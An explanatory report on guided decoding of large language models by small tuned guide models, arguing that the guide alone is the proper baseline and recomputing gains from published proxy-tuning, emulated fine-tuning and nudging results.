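# The small tuned guide model alone as a baseline for guided decoding of larger models

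## What is guided decoding, and what does the guide do on its own?

Guided decoding is a family of methods for steering a large language model while it writes, without changing the model itself. The steering often comes from a much smaller language model tuned for some purpose, such as following instructions or solving arithmetic problems. In most studies, the large model is untuned. At each step, the method uses both models' predictions to choose the next piece of text. The hope is to combine what the small model learned from tuning with the large model's wider abilities.

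This report calls the large model the base model, the small one the guide, and the two decoding together the combination. In most designs, the guide is also a complete language model that can answer the same question alone with far less computing. A high score for the combination therefore does not by itself show that the large model was worth running.

### Next-token prediction, pretraining and tuning

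A language model works with a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all of them. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, and adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *Select to Think* (2026), a paper on pairing small models with large ones, describes greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, as the typical method. The alternative is to draw a token at random according to the probabilities.

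Developers usually train such models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large and varied body of text. In tuning, developers continue training it on a much smaller, curated set of examples, and often add reinforcement learning from human preferences. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from the common hypothesis that knowledge and skills come from pretraining and that tuning mostly filters them. Guided decoding relies on some version of this idea. If tuning adds little that depends on size, the changes it makes to a small model might also work for a large one.

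A model that has only been pretrained tends to continue the user's text instead of replying to it. *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) shows how Llama-2-70b, a pretrained model with 70 billion parameters, responds to a word problem about slices of apple. It gives a wrong sum in one line and then starts copying out the question again. Tuning fixes most of this, but it takes a lot of compute for the largest models. The paper cites 11,776 GPU hours for just the reinforcement-learning stage of one model with 405 billion parameters. Outsiders may also be unable to tune proprietary models, because they cannot access the weights.

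### Proxy tuning

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, proposed proxy tuning, a way to get the effect of tuning from the logits alone. Besides the base model and the guide, it needs an untuned partner, which is the small model as it was before tuning. In their main experiments, the base model was Llama-2 at 13 or 70 billion parameters, the guide was the 7-billion-parameter chat version, and the untuned partner was the 7-billion-parameter pretrained version.

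To write one token, the program does the following:

1. It gives all three models the same text, meaning the prompt and whatever the combination has written so far.
2. It collects from each model a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
3. For each token it subtracts the untuned partner's logit from the guide's. The difference records what tuning changed in the small model.
4. It adds that difference to the base model's logit and applies softmax to the totals.
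5. It picks a token, appends it to the shared text and starts again.

In one line:

p(next token) = softmax(base + guide − untuned partner)

Because the addition is done token by token, the three models must share a vocabulary, though they need not come from the same family. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by converting each model's predictions into predictions over bytes, the units of stored text common to all models.

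The same paper gives the shortest justification of the formula. By definition, a tuned large model's logits equal the base model's logits plus the difference that tuning made. Computing that difference requires tuning the large model, so proxy tuning approximates it with the difference between the logits of the small tuned and untuned models. The approximation would be exact if tuning shifted the large model's logits by the same amounts as the small model's.

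Mitchell and colleagues had derived the same formula through a longer argument, under the name emulated fine-tuning. They treat tuning as maximizing a reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model. In the known solution to that problem, the tuned model's probability for a response is the pretrained model's probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. It follows that the logarithm of the ratio between tuned and pretrained probabilities can serve as the reward. One can therefore compute a reward from a small tuned model and its pretrained version, and apply it to a pretrained model of any size.

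A toy example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. The prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The token "What" represents pretrained models' tendency to follow a question with another question.

| Next token | Base model | Guide | Untuned partner | Guide − untuned partner | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 | 2 | 1 | +1 | 4 |
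| Sydney | 1 | 3 | 2 | +1 | 2 |
| What | 4 | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 |

Alone, the base model gives "What" a probability of 71% and "Canberra" 26%, so it ranks the right city above the wrong one but will probably not answer. The guide alone answers, but it gives "Sydney" 71%. Adding the difference between the two small models to the base model lowers the score of "What" by 4 and shifts both cities' scores by the same amount, which preserves the base model's ranking of the cities. The combination gives "Canberra" 87%. Advocates of the method have this case in mind, where the base model supplies the right city and the guide supplies the tendency to answer.

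Some versions multiply the difference by a weight α before adding it. Liu and colleagues left α out of their main experiments but varied it from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Answers became steadily more truthful as α rose, but their informativeness peaked at 0.4, perhaps because heavier tuning makes a model decline more questions. *ProxyThinker* (Xiao, Koo and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to models that reason about images and sets α to 0.5 by default.

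### The same sum from the guide's side

Addition does not care about order, so the three terms also group another way:

guide + (base − untuned partner)

Liu and colleagues point this out. The first grouping describes a large model with some tuning added. The second describes a small tuned model with a correction for size added. This correction, the term in brackets, is the large pretrained model's logits minus the small pretrained model's. It is called the scale contrast, and it is all that the large model contributes to the output. In the toy example, the scale contrast is +2 for "Canberra", −1 for "Sydney" and 0 for "What". Adding it to the guide's logits of 2, 3 and 0 gives 4, 2 and 0, as before.

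Under greedy decoding, the scale contrast changes the guide's choice only when it outweighs the guide's lead. The guide put "Sydney" ahead by 1 and the contrast favoured "Canberra" by 3, so the answer changed to "Canberra". Had the guide put "Sydney" ahead by 4, the answer would have stayed "Sydney", and the large model would have changed some probabilities but not the text.

Mitchell and colleagues describe their method as reweighting the small tuned model's probabilities by the ratio of the large pretrained model's probabilities to the small pretrained model's. They found that this shifted much probability at only a few tokens. In the response they print, about the calories in a cup of chopped cauliflower, they mark just two such places, one of them the calorie figure. This is a single example, and a few tokens can decide whether an answer is right, but it suggests that the combination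 and the guide produce the same text over long stretches.

The scale contrast can also hurt performance, because the larger pretrained model's preferences are not necessarily better for the task. Liu and colleagues used the regrouped form of the formula to explain why their combinations usually failed to beat the guide on programming problems.

If the base model and the untuned partner are the same model, the bracket is zero for every token and the formula returns the guide exactly. Mitchell and colleagues note the equivalent fact that equal sizes give back the original tuned model. Going from the guide alone to the combination therefore changes only the size of the pretrained model in the bracket, so the guide alone is the natural control for any claim about what the large model adds. The base model alone is the control for the difference between the guide and its untuned partner, since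 the formula returns the base model when those two are equal. A study that reports only the base model as a baseline has tested whether the guide's tuning matters, but not what size contributes.

When the weight α is not 1, replacing the base model with the untuned partner no longer yields the guide. At α = 0.5, for example, it yields a model halfway between the partner and the guide. The guide alone is then no longer a special case of the formula, but a user could still run it instead of guided decoding.

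### Nudging and chunk-level search

In nudging, a method from Fei and colleagues, the base model writes by default. When the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, the guide supplies the next word, and then the base model resumes. They recommend a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4. The rule is based on the finding that where a pretrained model is unsure of the next token, its tuned version tends to disagree with it, and that many of those disagreements concern phrasing and format. In most of their tests, the guide supplied only about a tenth of the final tokens.

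In one example, the question is how many of 39 girls and 4 boys missed selection for a basketball team if 26 were called back. Llama-2-70b alone answers 21 without showing any working. When a 13-billion-parameter chat model guides it, the guide opens the reply with "Sure, I'd" and the base model continues. At a later point where the base model is uncertain, the guide inserts "So, let's". The base model then works through the steps and reaches the correct answer, 17.

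The guide supplies whole words because the base model could turn a fragment into the wrong word. After the token "Sure", for example, the base model tended to add "ly", and answers that began with "Surely" were usually worse. Each time the guide intervenes, it drafts 16 tokens ahead. If the draft reaches the end of the answer, the program keeps all of it and stops. Otherwise, it keeps only the first word.

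Nudging doesn't need an untuned counterpart to the guide or a shared vocabulary. It also has no scale contrast, but the guide alone is still one end of its range. The base model generates all the text when the threshold is zero, and the guide generates all of it when the threshold is above 1. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) describes a later variant that keeps the threshold but, at uncertain points, averages the two models' probabilities instead of switching to the guide. The weights depend mainly on how confident each model is, and the variant picks the top token of the mixture.

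A third design works on passages. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses chunk-level beam search, which keeps several partial answers at once. The base model writes several short continuations of each. Each extended answer's score is the log probability the guide gives it minus the log probability the untuned partner gives it, so a high score means that tuning made the text more likely. The program keeps the few highest-scoring answers and repeats the process until they are complete, then returns the best one. In two of their tasks, Zhou and colleagues kept 4 partial answers and drew 4 continuations of each, each 5 tokens long. The small models can read the candidates as plain text, so vocabularies need not match, and the method works even on a model that outsiders can only sample from.

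Here the base model generates every token, and the guide only ranks the candidates. No search setting makes this method equivalent to using the guide alone, and comparing the two is a practical comparison of systems that could answer the same question.

The guide-only baseline applies only to guides that are language models. In *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) steer models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with a helper of 4 million. The helper accepts or rejects a token proposed by the large model, and after a rejection the program moves to the next candidate. Because the helper can only accept or reject, it cannot write a sentence and has no answer of its own to score.

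### The four systems in a full comparison

A complete test compares four systems on the same questions: the large base model alone, the guide alone, the two combined, and the large base model after its own weights have been tuned.

Comparing the combination with the base model shows whether steering had any effect. This is the easiest comparison to win when the base model is untuned, because a model that rambles or ignores the question scores badly regardless of its ability. Comparing the combination with the guide alone shows whether the large model contributed anything. Comparing it with the directly tuned large model shows how much is lost by steering the model instead of training it. Researchers usually treat the directly tuned model as a ceiling, but the combination can score higher. In tests by Fei and colleagues, a nudged OLMo-7b averaged 40.8 across eleven benchmarks, while the directly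 tuned OLMo-7b averaged 39.2.

The guide and the large model also need to be compared with each other, since a useful combination has to beat the better of the two. That is usually the guide, but in the instruction-following test by Zhou and colleagues it was the large model, which had already been instruction-tuned. Their search raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9%, using guides that won only about 10% alone. Finally, the gap between the guide's score and the directly tuned large model's score shows how much room there was to improve on the guide. If a large model scores almost no higher than a small one after the same tuning, no steering method can be expected to show much improvement on that test.

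*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* steers Llama-3.1-8B with a tuned OLMo-2 model of 1 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the base model scored 55.3%, the guide 51.9% and the combination 76.6%, a gain of more than 20 points over either model alone. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to open-ended instructions, the base model won 0.9% of comparisons and the combination won 33.5%. The guide alone also won 33.5%, so combining it with the larger model did not improve its score. The paper states that the combination consistently outperforms both components, but its table shows a tie with the guide on this benchmark.

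The table has no directly tuned large model, so it can't show why the two tied. Model size may add little on AlpacaEval 2 under this tuning recipe, or it may add a good deal that proxy tuning did not capture. Tuning Llama-3.1-8B directly with the OLMo recipe would settle this. Zhou and colleagues also left direct tuning out of their instruction-following test, because they could not reproduce how others had trained the small models.

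Studies that run the guide alone don't always use it as a control. Gan and colleagues report all four systems side by side, but they describe the guide's solo run as a way "to prove qualification for guidance". On that reading, a high score confirms that the guide is fit to steer. But it also means the combination has to score higher to show any gain over the guide alone.

Proxy tuning runs the large model and both small ones for every token, while the guide alone needs one small model. If the combination's answers are no better than the guide's, the sensible choice is to deploy the guide alone. Such a tie may still interest a researcher who wants to know what size and tuning each contribute, which was the first aim of Mitchell and colleagues.

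## How does the choice of baseline change the reported gain?

The four scores in a full comparison can give very different headline figures, depending on which one a researcher subtracts. Let B stand for the base model's score on a test, G for the guide-only score, C for the combination's score and T for the directly tuned large model's score. The main measures are then:

- gain over the base = C − B
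- gain over the guide = C − G
- gain over the stronger of the two = C − max(B, G)
- gap closed from the base = (C − B) / (T − B)
- gap closed from the guide = (C − G) / (T − G)

On tests where a lower score is better, such as the share of toxic replies, the stronger model is the one with the lower score. The gains change sign, but the ratios stay the same.

The three gains are measured in points on the test. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, the combination tied with the guide on AlpacaEval 2, so it gained 32.6 points over the base but none over the guide, which was the stronger model. In the instruction-following test by Zhou and colleagues, the large model was stronger, and the combination gained about 28 points over the guides but only 3.5 over the large model. The gain over the stronger model is always the smaller of the two figures, which makes it the hardest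 of the three gains to inflate.

Studies of people working with AI advice have the same problem. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that in many studies, people did better with AI mainly because the AI was more accurate than they were, and they could simply have followed its advice every time. A meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, therefore compares each human–AI pair with whichever of the two does better alone. On average, the pairs do not beat that baseline, according to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, which reanalysed the same 74 studies and partly attributes the result to experiments that gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

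### Performance gap recovered

Both versions of gap closed are ratios with a floor that counts as 0% and a ceiling that counts as 100%. They use the same ceiling, the directly tuned large model, and differ only in the floor.

A well-known measure from a neighbouring field takes the small model as its floor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a weak model can supervise a much stronger one. They tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and tuned a large pretrained model on those labels, mistakes included. For the ceiling, they tuned the same large model on correct answers. Their measure is called performance gap recovered, or PGR, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes it out as

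PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

The measure used in weak-to-strong training becomes the gap closed from the guide's score if the guide counts as the weak model and the combination replaces the large model trained on the weak model's labels. The setups differ in that weak-to-strong training uses the small model only to write the labels, while guided decoding runs it for every answer.

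Burns and colleagues had good reason to use the small model's score as the floor, because a large model trained on a small model's labels might just learn to copy it, and a perfect copy has a PGR of zero. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80% with an extra training term that rewarded confidence in its own predictions. On the task of predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the usual figure was only about 10%. In 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported a PGR of 0.23 for methods that two human researchers had refined for a week, and 0.97 for methods that AI agents later found.

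PGR doesn't include the large model's score before tuning, so it can't show whether that model would have done just as well without the weak labels. To address this, *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a second ratio, which compares the result with a large model tuned directly on whatever small set of correct labels is available. If that baseline has the lower error, the weak-to-strong procedure isn't worth running, even if its PGR is high.

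### The Llama 2 instruction-tuning results

Liu and colleagues instead used the base model as the baseline in their 2024 paper on proxy tuning. Their "gap closed" is how much of the gap between the base and Llama 2's own chat models the method closes, which fits their aim of matching direct tuning. The Llama 2 models are long out of date, but the paper's main table includes all four systems, so a reader can calculate every measure from it.

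The table below covers four tests. AlpacaFarm has 805 open-ended instructions, and the score is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's reply to one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. GSM is the paper's name for the GSM8K word problems. In ToxiGen, the model is given a list of hateful sentences about a group, and the score is how often it continues with something toxic, so lower is better. TruthfulQA appears once as multiple choice and once with free answers, and the free-answer score is the share of replies that are both true and informative. The guide is always the 7-billion-parameter (7B) chat model. The last two columns are computed from the printed scores.

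| Test | Base size | Base model | Guide | Combination | Directly tuned | Gap closed from the base | Gap closed from the guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 13B | 2.1 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 87.3 | 95% | 19% |
| AlpacaFarm | 70B | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | 70% |
| GSM | 13B | 6.6 | 23.0 | 26.4 | 32.4 | 77% | 36% |
| GSM | 70B | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 31% |
| ToxiGen (lower is better) | 13B | 70.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 99.9% | undefined |
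| ToxiGen (lower is better) | 70B | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | undefined |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 13B | 38.6 | 55.9 | 57.4 | 61.6 | 82% | 26% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 70B | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA, free answers | 13B | 49.1 | 81.3 | 82.0 | 80.4 | 105% | −78% |
| TruthfulQA, free answers | 70B | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% | −224% |

On AlpacaFarm at 13B, the combination gains 81.3 points over the base out of a possible 85.2, or 95%, but only 0.9 points over the guide out of a possible 4.8, or 19%. On GSM at 70B the two percentages are closer, at 53% over the base and 31% over the guide, because the guide is weak at arithmetic and leaves the large model more room to improve on it.

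The two ratios are tied together by the guide's own result. Let g be the gap that the guide closes from the base when it answers alone, (G − B) / (T − B). Then

gap closed from the base = g + (1 − g) × gap closed from the guide

On AlpacaFarm at 13B, the small tuned guide alone closes 94.4% of the gap (g), and combining it with the larger model closes 95.4%.

Averaging over the five settings gives the guide a score on the paper's own headline measure:

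| Base model | Guide alone (computed) | Combination (computed) | Combination (as printed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | 87.2% | 91.8% | 91.1% |
| 70B | 76.3% | 87.3% | 88.1% |

The averages computed from the table differ from the printed ones by less than a point, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The gap between the two computed columns is the large model's contribution, which is about 5 percentage points of gap closed at 13B and 11 at 70B. In test scores, the average gain over the base is about 44 points at both sizes, while the gain over the guide is 1.3 points at 13B and 4.3 at 70B.

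Liu and colleagues openly report the guide's scores at the top of the table, in a row for the directly tuned 7B model. They state that the combination beats the guide everywhere except for a difference of 0.1 on ToxiGen. This is nearly right, since the combination wins eight of the ten comparisons, ties one and loses one. But a reader who sees only the headline figures of 91% and 88% can't tell how much of each the small model would have achieved alone.

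The choice of baseline also changes whether steering a larger model looks more worthwhile. Measured from the base model, the 70B combination closed slightly less of the gap to the directly tuned model than the 13B combination did (88.1% against 91.1%), which wrongly suggests that the larger size contributes less. Measured from the guide, the 70B combination gained more than the 13B one in all five settings. It closed a smaller share of the gap from the base because the directly tuned 70B model is further ahead of the guide than the directly tuned 13B model is, so the guide alone closes only 76% of the gap at 70B, compared with 87% at 13B.

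### Why an untuned model is a weak floor

The sample replies in the paper suggest that Llama-2-13B's win rate of 2.1% reflects something other than a lack of ability. Asked to name famous actors who started on Broadway, the model wrote an introductory line and then repeated the title of a Yahoo Answers page until it ran out of space. On the first GSM problem, about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs, it answered "$16" without showing any working, while the combination went through the steps and reached the correct answer of $18.

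The scoring rule for GSM makes this worse. Liu and colleagues took the last number in the reply as the answer and set no stop sequence, so a model that solved the problem and kept writing would be marked on whatever number came last. ToxiGen's floor has even less to do with ability, because the prompt asks the model to complete a list of hateful statements and a pretrained model does so. On TruthfulQA, the chat models also received a system prompt asking for honest and safe answers, which the paper reports improved their scores dramatically. The base model did not get this prompt when it answered alone, so some of the gain over the base may come from the prompt. This affects the gain over the guide less, since the guide had the same system prompt both alone and in the combination.

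How much ability the low scores conceal is visible in Meta's own report on these models. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, tested them on the same kind of problems with eight worked examples in the prompt:

| GSM8K accuracy | No examples (Liu and colleagues) | Eight examples (Touvron and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 6.6 | 28.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 9.6 | 56.8 |

The examples show the model what a worked answer looks like without changing its weights. With them, the 70B base model scored higher than the combination (32.0) and even the directly tuned 70B model (51.8), both of which answered without examples. Liu and colleagues left examples out because Llama 2's chat models struggle to follow the examples' format and tend to answer all the questions in the prompt, so the two columns are not a fair comparison. Still, a user with access to the 70B model could have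 typed in eight examples, and against that option the combination's gain over the stronger of the two is −24.8 points. Burns and colleagues saw a similar pattern on seven language tasks, where five examples in the prompt did little for most model sizes but brought the largest models close to tuned performance on many of the tasks.

Some of the gain reported after reinforcement learning can come from a change in answer format. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured this share in models of 7 billion parameters, comparing them before and after training on problems whose answers a program can check. Scoring programs for such models often look for the answer inside a typeset box. On one multiple-choice question, the untrained model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model put the letter B in a box, so a program that reads only boxes marked the untrained model wrong.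 Lyu rescored the stored outputs with a program that accepts a clearly stated answer, boxed or not. On general-knowledge and science questions, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of it came from format. The share was 77% when other language models scored the replies instead. A 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe showed almost no format gain, so the share found for one pair of models can't be assumed for another.

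A base model can also lose points by reaching the token limit before it finishes its answer. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from, which had already learned to reason at length. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens per answer, 82% of the change in score came from changes in how often the models finished within the limit. On the problems where training had helped most at the lower limit, the starting models scored 0.44 at that limit and the trained models scored 0.68. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 0.80 on the same problems.

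Changing the first word of the baseline's answers can shrink the reported gain. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a pretrained 4-billion-parameter model that solved 10.0% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and 19.3% after reinforcement learning. Forcing the pretrained model to begin each answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised its score to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain from training. A combination that uses the trained model's token wherever the two models disagree, about 4% of the time, scored 18.4%. That is a gain of 8.4 points over the plain pretrained model, but only 5.2 over the pretrained model with the forced opening.

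Larger effects are possible when something other than a guide chooses among the base model's outputs. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 8.8 to 44.5 on AlpacaEval 2 without changing its weights, by steering it with a reward score. This is weaker evidence about the base model itself, because the reward adds outside information about what makes a good reply. It does show that the same weights can score far above 8.8.

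Weak baselines like this have misled readers before. In an essay on seven widely read reinforcement learning papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that most reported much lower scores for the starting models than standard evaluations give. In quite a few cases the trained model did worse than a properly tested starting model.

In guided decoding, the gain over the large base model counts every improvement in format that comes from tuning as a benefit of combining the models. The gain over the small tuned guide mostly excludes these improvements, because the guide and the combination both benefit from the tuning. Differences in format can still affect this gain if the combination follows the format less reliably than the guide does.

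### When the guide is a misleading floor

Measuring the gap closed from the guide also has problems, most of which appear in the Llama 2 table. On ToxiGen, for example, the guide and the directly tuned models all score 0.0, so the gap between them is zero and the ratio is undefined.

A small denominator is nearly as bad, because it magnifies noise. The 19% on AlpacaFarm at 13B rests on a difference of 0.9 points, or about seven of the 805 instructions. If the two runs were independent samples, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.9 points, twice the difference. Seven fewer wins would have reduced the 19% to zero and seven more would have doubled it, while the gap closed from the base would have stayed between 94% and 97%. That stability is the one real advantage of measuring from the base, though it comes from dividing by a large number that is a poor measure of the large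 model's contribution. The 9.0-point difference on GSM at 70B is much less likely to be noise, since it amounts to about 119 of 1,319 problems, or more than five standard errors by the same calculation.

On TruthfulQA with free answers, the ratio fails for a different reason. The guide scores 81.3, higher than the directly tuned large models at 80.4 and 79.6, so the denominator is negative. The combination has the best score of the four systems at both sizes, yet the formula gives it −78% and −224%. The ratio can also make a bad result look good. If a guide scored 80, the tuned large model 78 and the combination 79, the ratio would be 50%, even though the combination scored below the guide.

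Zhang and colleagues' experiment is an extreme case. The model lending its tokens is the trained version of the base model, so the guide is also the ceiling, and the gap closed from the guide is undefined by design. They instead use the gap closed from the base, which they call the recovery rate. This is a sensible choice for their purpose, which is to find out which tokens carry the effect of training. Their figures also show that such ratios are imprecise even with a larger denominator. The recovery rate on AIME is 90.5%, with a 95% interval from 77.0% to 108.6%, and on an easier set of mathematics problems it is 106.6%.

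Ratios from different pairs of models are also hard to compare. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found on an image-recognition benchmark that PGR was high when the weak model was already close to the ceiling and fell steadily as the weak model got further from it. Burns and colleagues kept the weak model fixed and found that as the strong model got larger, PGR fell on chess puzzles but rose on language tasks. A PGR of 40% may therefore reflect an easy pairing as much as a good method, and the reader needs the four raw scores to tell.

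Averaging makes an unstable ratio worse, since one tiny denominator can dominate the mean. Lyu avoids this by summing the gains before dividing and by leaving out comparisons where the reported gain is not clearly above zero. When the Llama 2 gains are summed before dividing, with all five settings included, the combination gained 6.4 of the 19.0 points available above the guide at 13B (34%) and 21.6 of 47.4 at 70B (46%). Without the free-answer form of TruthfulQA, where the tuned models trail the guide, the figures are 29% and 36%. These figures are rough because the sums mix win rates with accuracies. By each of them, the large model supplied between a quarter and a half of what direct tuning would have added to the guide, which is a real contribution but much less than 91% or 88%.

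## Does the large base model add knowledge that the guide lacks?

If facts come mainly from pretraining, and larger models retain more of them, then a large base model should help most on questions of fact. Tuning on examples of good replies can teach a small model to answer directly and in the right format, but it is unlikely to teach the model an obscure birthplace that it never learned in pretraining. The combination should therefore beat the guide clearly on knowledge tests, and by more as the base model grows. A gain over the base model alone wouldn't test this, because a pretrained model can fail to give an answer it has learned. TruthfulQA, where the Llama 2 combinations also beat the guide, is not a clean test either, because its scores reflect caution as well as knowledge.

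### Emulated fine-tuning

Mitchell and colleagues designed emulated fine-tuning to test the hypothesis directly. The formula is the one used in proxy tuning, but they ran it in both directions. For each family of models, they compared four systems:

- the small tuned model alone, which is the guide
- the large tuned model alone
- an "up-scaled" model, which adds the small model's tuning difference to the large pretrained model
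- a "down-scaled" model, which adds the large model's tuning difference to the small pretrained model

Up-scaling is ordinary guided decoding. Down-scaling has little practical use, because anyone who can run it already has the large tuned model, which takes less compute to run alone. The study includes down-scaling as a control: if facts come from pretraining, enlarging only the tuning half of the sum should improve accuracy little. The study does not test the large pretrained model alone, so it does not measure the gain over that base.

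The model families were Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon, with small models of 7 billion parameters and large pretrained models of 65, 70 and 180 billion. Each system answered 256 prompts from Anthropic's collection of everyday chatbot requests, such as asking for film recommendations. It also answered 256 from ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, often of scientific or political topics. GPT-4 graded each reply's factuality by counting inaccuracies, and its helpfulness by estimating the probability that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied.

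Mitchell and colleagues then rescaled the scores so that the guide, the small tuned model, got 0 and the large tuned model got 1. The up-scaled model's score is therefore the fraction of the gap between them that it closed. Averaged over the three families and both datasets, up-scaling closed nearly 70% of the gap in factuality. It improved helpfulness by less. Down-scaling improved helpfulness more than factuality. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, because the guide is the baseline and the down-scaled control behaves as predicted.

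The 70% figure is less reliable than the pattern. For Llama 1, no tuned model larger than 33 billion parameters was available, so the ceiling model was smaller than the 65-billion-parameter base model under test, which makes a high score easier to reach. Scoring by the number of errors also favours replies that state fewer facts. The rescaled score doesn't show how many errors were made, and that number can be small. In a side experiment, the up-scaled Llama 2 model made 0.30 errors per prompt, so a small change in the count could change the rescaled score a lot.

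The grader was also imperfect. Mitchell and colleagues had people and GPT-4 check 100 ELI5 answers for any factual error, and the two agreed on only 61. The researchers examined 30 of the disagreements and found GPT-4 right in 77% of them. If that rate holds for all 39 disagreements, GPT-4 misjudged about 9 of the 100 answers, besides any that both it and the people got wrong. Random mistakes would make the difference between systems harder to see without favouring one of them.

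### Trivia questions

Liu and colleagues used TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions with fixed answers, which avoids the need for a judge. For the guide, they tuned Llama-2-7B on about 88,000 of the questions instead of using a general chat model. They tested it on 11,313 others and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference answer or a listed alias. They also tuned the 13B and 70B models directly on the same training set. The last two columns of the table are computed from the printed scores.

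| Base size | Base model | Guide | Combination | Directly tuned | Gain over the guide | Gap closed from the guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | 36.8 | 55.8 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 0.1 | 3% |
| 70B | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 6.9 | 95% |

At 13B, the large model added nothing measurable. Proxy tuning scored 0.1 points higher than the guide alone, a difference of about 11 questions and well within the standard error of roughly 0.7 points. Direct tuning of the 13B model beat the guide by 3.7 points, so proxy tuning missed nearly all of the available improvement. At 70B, proxy tuning achieved almost all of direct tuning's gain over the guide. The two sizes look much more alike when measured from the base model, with proxy tuning closing 84% of the gap between the base and directly tuned models at 13B and 98% at 70B.

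One possible reason for the difference is the small gap in size between the 7B and 13B models. If the two pretrained models have learned mostly the same trivia, subtracting one's outputs from the other's may leave as much noise as knowledge. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and with only two sizes it can't show where scale begins to help.

Exact matching understates the base models' knowledge, since an untuned model that gives the right name inside a longer reply gets no credit. Liu and colleagues chose it to measure task performance, including the expected style, rather than underlying ability. The 6.9-point gain over the guide at 70B is therefore much better evidence of added knowledge than the 17.5-point gain over the base.

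### MMLU and commonsense questions

The widest set of results comes from nudging, the method in which the guide supplies a word wherever the base model is uncertain. Fei and colleagues tested three pairs: Llama-2-70b with a 7B chat model as guide, Gemma-2-27b with a 2B guide, and OLMo-7b with a 1B guide. They tested knowledge with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. They also ran five tests that they class as commonsense reasoning: ARC-Challenge (school science), CommonsenseQA (everyday facts), StrategyQA (questions that require combining several facts), a test on calendar dates, and a test on whether statements involving sport are plausible.

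Each test used up to 1,000 questions. The prompt contained no worked examples and asked the model to go through its reasoning. GPT-4o checked the final answer against the reference. The scores therefore reflect some reasoning and instruction following as well as knowledge. In the table, the "stronger" model is the base model or the guide, whichever scored higher alone.

| Test | Family | Base model | Guide | Combination | Directly tuned | Gain over the guide | Gain over the stronger |
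|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 | 26.6 | 40.9 | 57.4 | 57.4 | +16.5 | +16.5 |
| MMLU | Gemma 2 | 17.7 | 57.5 | 66.8 | 75.1 | +9.3 | +9.3 |
| MMLU | OLMo | 22.5 | 31.6 | 41.3 | 49.8 | +9.7 | +9.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama 2 | 78.3 | 54.1 | 75.9 | 77.6 | +21.8 | −2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 | 24.2 | 78.6 | 88.9 | 92.7 | +10.3 | +10.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | OLMo | 37.1 | 37.1 | 47.0 | 60.3 | +9.9 | +9.9 |
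| CommonsenseQA | Llama 2 | 42.2 | 52.2 | 59.2 | 70.3 | +7.0 | +7.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | Gemma 2 | 16.0 | 70.0 | 69.8 | 71.7 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | OLMo | 71.0 | 56.6 | 68.5 | 70.9 | +11.9 | −2.5 |
| StrategyQA | Llama 2 | 62.7 | 50.4 | 60.0 | 58.9 | +9.6 | −2.7 |
| StrategyQA | Gemma 2 | 21.3 | 53.4 | 62.3 | 70.6 | +8.9 | +8.9 |
| StrategyQA | OLMo | 40.6 | 64.2 | 62.9 | 61.3 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
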